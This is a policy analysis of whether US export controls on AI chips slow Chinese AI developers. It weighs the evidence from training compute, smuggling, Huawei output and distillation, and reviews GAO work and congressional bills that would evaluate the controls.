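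If chips were scarce, Chinese developers should also be doing fewer large training runs. DeepSeek's pre-training compute about tripled in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, but it would have more than quadrupled at the threefold yearly growth assumed above. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, K3 took about six times as much compute as V3. K3 came out 19 months after V3, so that increase is slightly faster than threefold a year. Two developers are too few to establish a trend, and neither figure includes post-training, where developers now spend more of their compute.

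A lack of money could also explain smaller training runs. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise funds. A laboratory that can't pay for 20,000 chips will train a smaller model whether or not the US government allows the sale.

Chinese purchasing plans may be more reliable evidence than what executives say. Banyan Hill reports that Reuters examined more than 150 government documents, construction contracts and investment plans, and found over $3.2 billion worth of Chinese computing projects that call for restricted Nvidia chips. One $873 million project in Fujian province specifies the H100. Planners who could get equally good Chinese chips would have little reason to ask for banned ones. But the planners also seem to expect to get the H100s, which suggests that enforcement is weak. The dollar amounts cover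 whole facilities, some of which are still unbuilt.

### Evidence that the controls fail or backfire

Critics of the export controls often point to Chinese gains in efficiency. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the restrictions pushed Chinese companies to get more out of weaker chips, and that their progress now depends less on the amount of hardware. DeepSeek, for example, wrote software to work around the slow links between H800 chips, which it would have had less reason to do if Nvidia had been free to sell it the H100.

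The example also shows that the control made DeepSeek's engineers spend time on a problem that American developers did not have. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier". A developer with better methods and ten times the chips still gets further than one with only the methods.

James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security said that advancing the frontier takes more and more compute, while the compute needed to reach any given level of capability keeps falling. Chinese companies can therefore keep matching last year's American models on modest hardware without ever catching up. Because they publish many of their methods, American developers can use those methods too. If a technique doubles everyone's effective compute, the ratio between the two countries stays the same, and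 so does the lag.

The other main argument is that the controls are creating a stronger Chinese competitor. Huawei supplied a fifth of China's AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, according to the broker Everbright Securities. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate supporters, makes this argument. He accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects but argues that "delays are not the same as strategic success".

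Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market is a poor measure of whether the export controls work, because it rises when American sales fall. Suppose China buys 40 Chinese chips and 60 American ones. If the American number falls to 4 and the Chinese number stays at 40, the Chinese share rises from 40 to 91 percent, although the country gets fewer than half as many new chips. An evaluator needs to know the number of chips and their speed.

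Those numbers are in dispute. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, puts Huawei's shipments in China at 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 in the same period of 2025, but gives no source. The 2025 figure exceeds the 200,000 that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS gave as the most Huawei could make in that entire year. The two figures could both be right if the column counts simpler chips, or chips that Huawei assembled from its stock of Taiwanese parts, but otherwise one of them is badly wrong.

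The same column compares the chip controls with a law from 1998, when Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. The precedent shows that export controls can make American companies lose customers. It is less useful for predicting what China can build, because the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that Chinese chip makers need.

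Even a commentator in Chinese state media, the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang, accepts that the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, remain a bottleneck. He also expects the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time", according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. The article reports that the chip maker SMIC raised its total monthly capacity by about 10 percent in a year, but this includes chips for cars and household appliances, so it is weak evidence about AI chip production.

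The controls also did not cause all of the growth since 2022. Representative Greg Stanton, who wants Congress to order an evaluation, said Beijing's push for self-reliance was long-standing and had accelerated since then. Only the acceleration could count against the controls, and nobody has measured it.

Better evidence of a successful switch to domestic chips may come from new models. The Korea Times reports that DeepSeek is said to be training its next flagship on Huawei chips, and Wu has said that Alibaba is training the next Qwen models on its own chips. Until recently, Chinese developers used domestic chips mostly for running finished models. If a model trained entirely on Huawei chips came within a few months of the best American models, it would be strong evidence that controls on Nvidia's chips no longer mattered much. If DeepSeek releases its next model's weights, outsiders may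 be able to check whether it was trained on Huawei chips, using the fingerprinting method that linked V4 to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Castro also writes that much of China's computing power sits unused. This seems to contradict the executives, but both could be right. Old chips scattered across many small data centers are of little use for training a model like K3, which needs thousands of fast chips close together.

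Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives two reasons for the controls' failure: smuggling has undermined enforcement, and AI has outgrown a policy focused on hardware. More BIS agents and better tracking would help if smuggling is the main problem, but even perfect enforcement would achieve little if hardware no longer matters as much. The executives' complaints count against the second explanation, because a company that did not need more chips would not warn its investors about a shortage.

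### What the government has evaluated

GAO's December 2024 report reviewed how BIS wrote and carried out three rules from 2022 and 2023. GAO read 145 public comments and interviewed four companies, one outside lawyer and two industry associations. It described how companies complied and what they found difficult, such as unclear definitions. GAO stated that it "did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives."

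BIS officials told GAO that companies were generally complying with the controls, but companies can comply even if the controls achieve very little. GAO noted that some companies had redesigned their chips to perform just below the limits. Nvidia did this with the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3.

GAO announced two further reports, one on enforcement and cooperation with allies and the other on the bureau's processes and resources. Neither topic includes the controls' effect on China.

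Congress gave NIST $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate how far they lag behind American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). A House draft of the State Department's 2027 budget would also require a report comparing Chinese and American AI. Both assessments would describe where China stands but not explain the reasons for it.

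The proposal that comes closest to a real evaluation is H.R. 8287, which Stanton and Representative Darrell Issa introduced on 15 April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026) would give the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research 360 days to report on every US control on chips and chip-making equipment for China, in coordination with BIS and the Director of National Intelligence. For each control, the report would have to cover:

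- its stated purpose when the government imposed it
- its impact on China's military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities
- its impact on China's ability to make and acquire advanced chips, and on the revenue and market share of its chip industry
- its impact on Chinese AI, including computing capacity
- the revenue American companies lost, and whether it went to Chinese companies or to companies in allied countries
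- whether the control has been and remains effective.

The bureau would post the report on the department's website and could add a classified annex.

Several parts of this are well designed. An evaluator who has to start from the original purpose can't quietly replace it with one the control happened to meet. The Bureau of Intelligence and Research would lead the work, so BIS would not be grading its own rules. Asking about lost revenue would directly test the satellite comparison.

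But the bill sets no method for estimating what would have happened without the controls, and it requires quantitative evidence only "to the maximum extent practicable". Judging the controls one by one may also be impossible, because their effects depend on each other. Refusing to sell the H200 matters much more if restrictions on equipment keep Huawei from making a substitute. The bureau would have to consult the chip industry, which knows its Chinese customers well but wants to sell to them. The bill requires only one report, although the rules change almost every year.

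The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 43 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), dates the vote to 22 April and lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it or attach it to another bill first.

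A second proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025), would collect more of the data. It would require the Commerce Department to report annually, starting 180 days after the bill becomes law and continuing for three more years. The reports would cover the training compute of important Chinese models, the chips used for them and how the developers got those chips, the computing power of the five best-equipped Chinese organizations, remote access, and the share of China's computing power that comes from diverted chips. The department would also have to assess how well the controls restrict China's access to technology, a narrower question than how they affect what China can do.

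The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 47 to 0 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner prepared their own version in August. That version, the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), would have the Commerce and State departments write the report together and draw on existing intelligence products. Both versions would require the public part of the report to include the number of AI chips China made in the past year and a projection for the next, which would expose disagreements like the one over Huawei's output.

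Its House sponsor, Representative James Moylan, also offered the text as an amendment to the 2027 defense bill, but there is no sign that it became part of the final package. Congressional leaders have cleared three chip measures for that package, all of which add restrictions. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, the Chip Security Act would require tracking or inventories, and the Match Act would further restrict chip-making tools. Eastland describes no requirement to measure their effects.

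The Senate's intelligence bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to assess a country before the government approves exports of advanced AI technology to it, according to Eastern Mirror's *Ukraine intelligence support stays in focus in US Senate bill*. The assessment would cover the country's own export controls and its ties to China and Russia. Assessing risk before a sale could prevent some diversion, but it would not show afterwards whether refusing or allowing the sale made a difference.

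The agencies may have a classified estimate of the controls' effect, but none has publicly mentioned one. The two committee votes suggest that many lawmakers are not satisfied with the information they have received.

### Indicators that would separate the explanations

Most of the necessary measurements appear in these bills, in CAISI's tests or in the records of American companies. They are much more informative together, because each explanation for a shorter lag predicts a different combination of results. In the table, "same" means no faster than the usual trend.

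| Why the lag became shorter | Chips available to Chinese developers | Training compute of their best models | Capability for a given amount of compute | Exchanges copied from American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More smuggling or renting | More, mostly American | Higher | Same | Same |
| More Chinese-made chips | More, mostly Chinese | Higher | Same | Same |
| Better training methods | Same | Same | Higher | Same |
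| More distillation | Same | Same | Higher, mainly in the copied skills | More |
| Slower American progress | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Better methods and distillation are the hardest to tell apart, since both let a developer achieve more with the same chips. Company logs and test scores for separate skills would help distinguish them. If a model improved mostly in coding after its developer had copied millions of coding answers, distillation would be the more likely cause. Better methods would be more likely if the model improved across all skills and its developer had published a technique that other laboratories could reproduce.

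No single body has all four kinds of measurement. H.R. 8287 would bring several of them together, but only once.

The controls act mainly on chips, so an evaluator would still need to estimate how many chips Chinese developers would have had without the controls. License applications help with this because they show what companies wanted to buy. For example, ByteDance and Alibaba asked to put 1.12 million H200s in Southeast Asia. Companies may ask for more than they expect to get, so the applications give a rough upper limit.

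If the November 2026 rule works, laboratories that relied heavily on rented chips, such as Moonshot, should fall behind those with large stockpiles, such as ByteDance. But American companies tightened their defenses against distillation at about the same time. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months as both pressures take effect. Moonshot both rented chips and distilled models on a large scale, so either pressure could explain a slowdown there. A developer that did a lot of one and little of the other would be more informative, but China has only a handful of leading laboratories to compare.

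Evaluators will also have to wait to see the rule's effects. Existing data centers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license, and pre-training a large model can take months, so most Chinese models released before mid-2027 will reflect chips their developers could use before the rule.

Forecasts made before a rule takes effect can serve as a rough baseline. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long". If no Chinese model reaches that level until late 2027, the delay would be some evidence that the new restrictions had worked. But two forecasts from businessmen with products to promote are a weak baseline. Before the chip measures in the defense bill take effect, an agency could ask a few dozen independent analysts for dated predictions, both with and without those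 measures.
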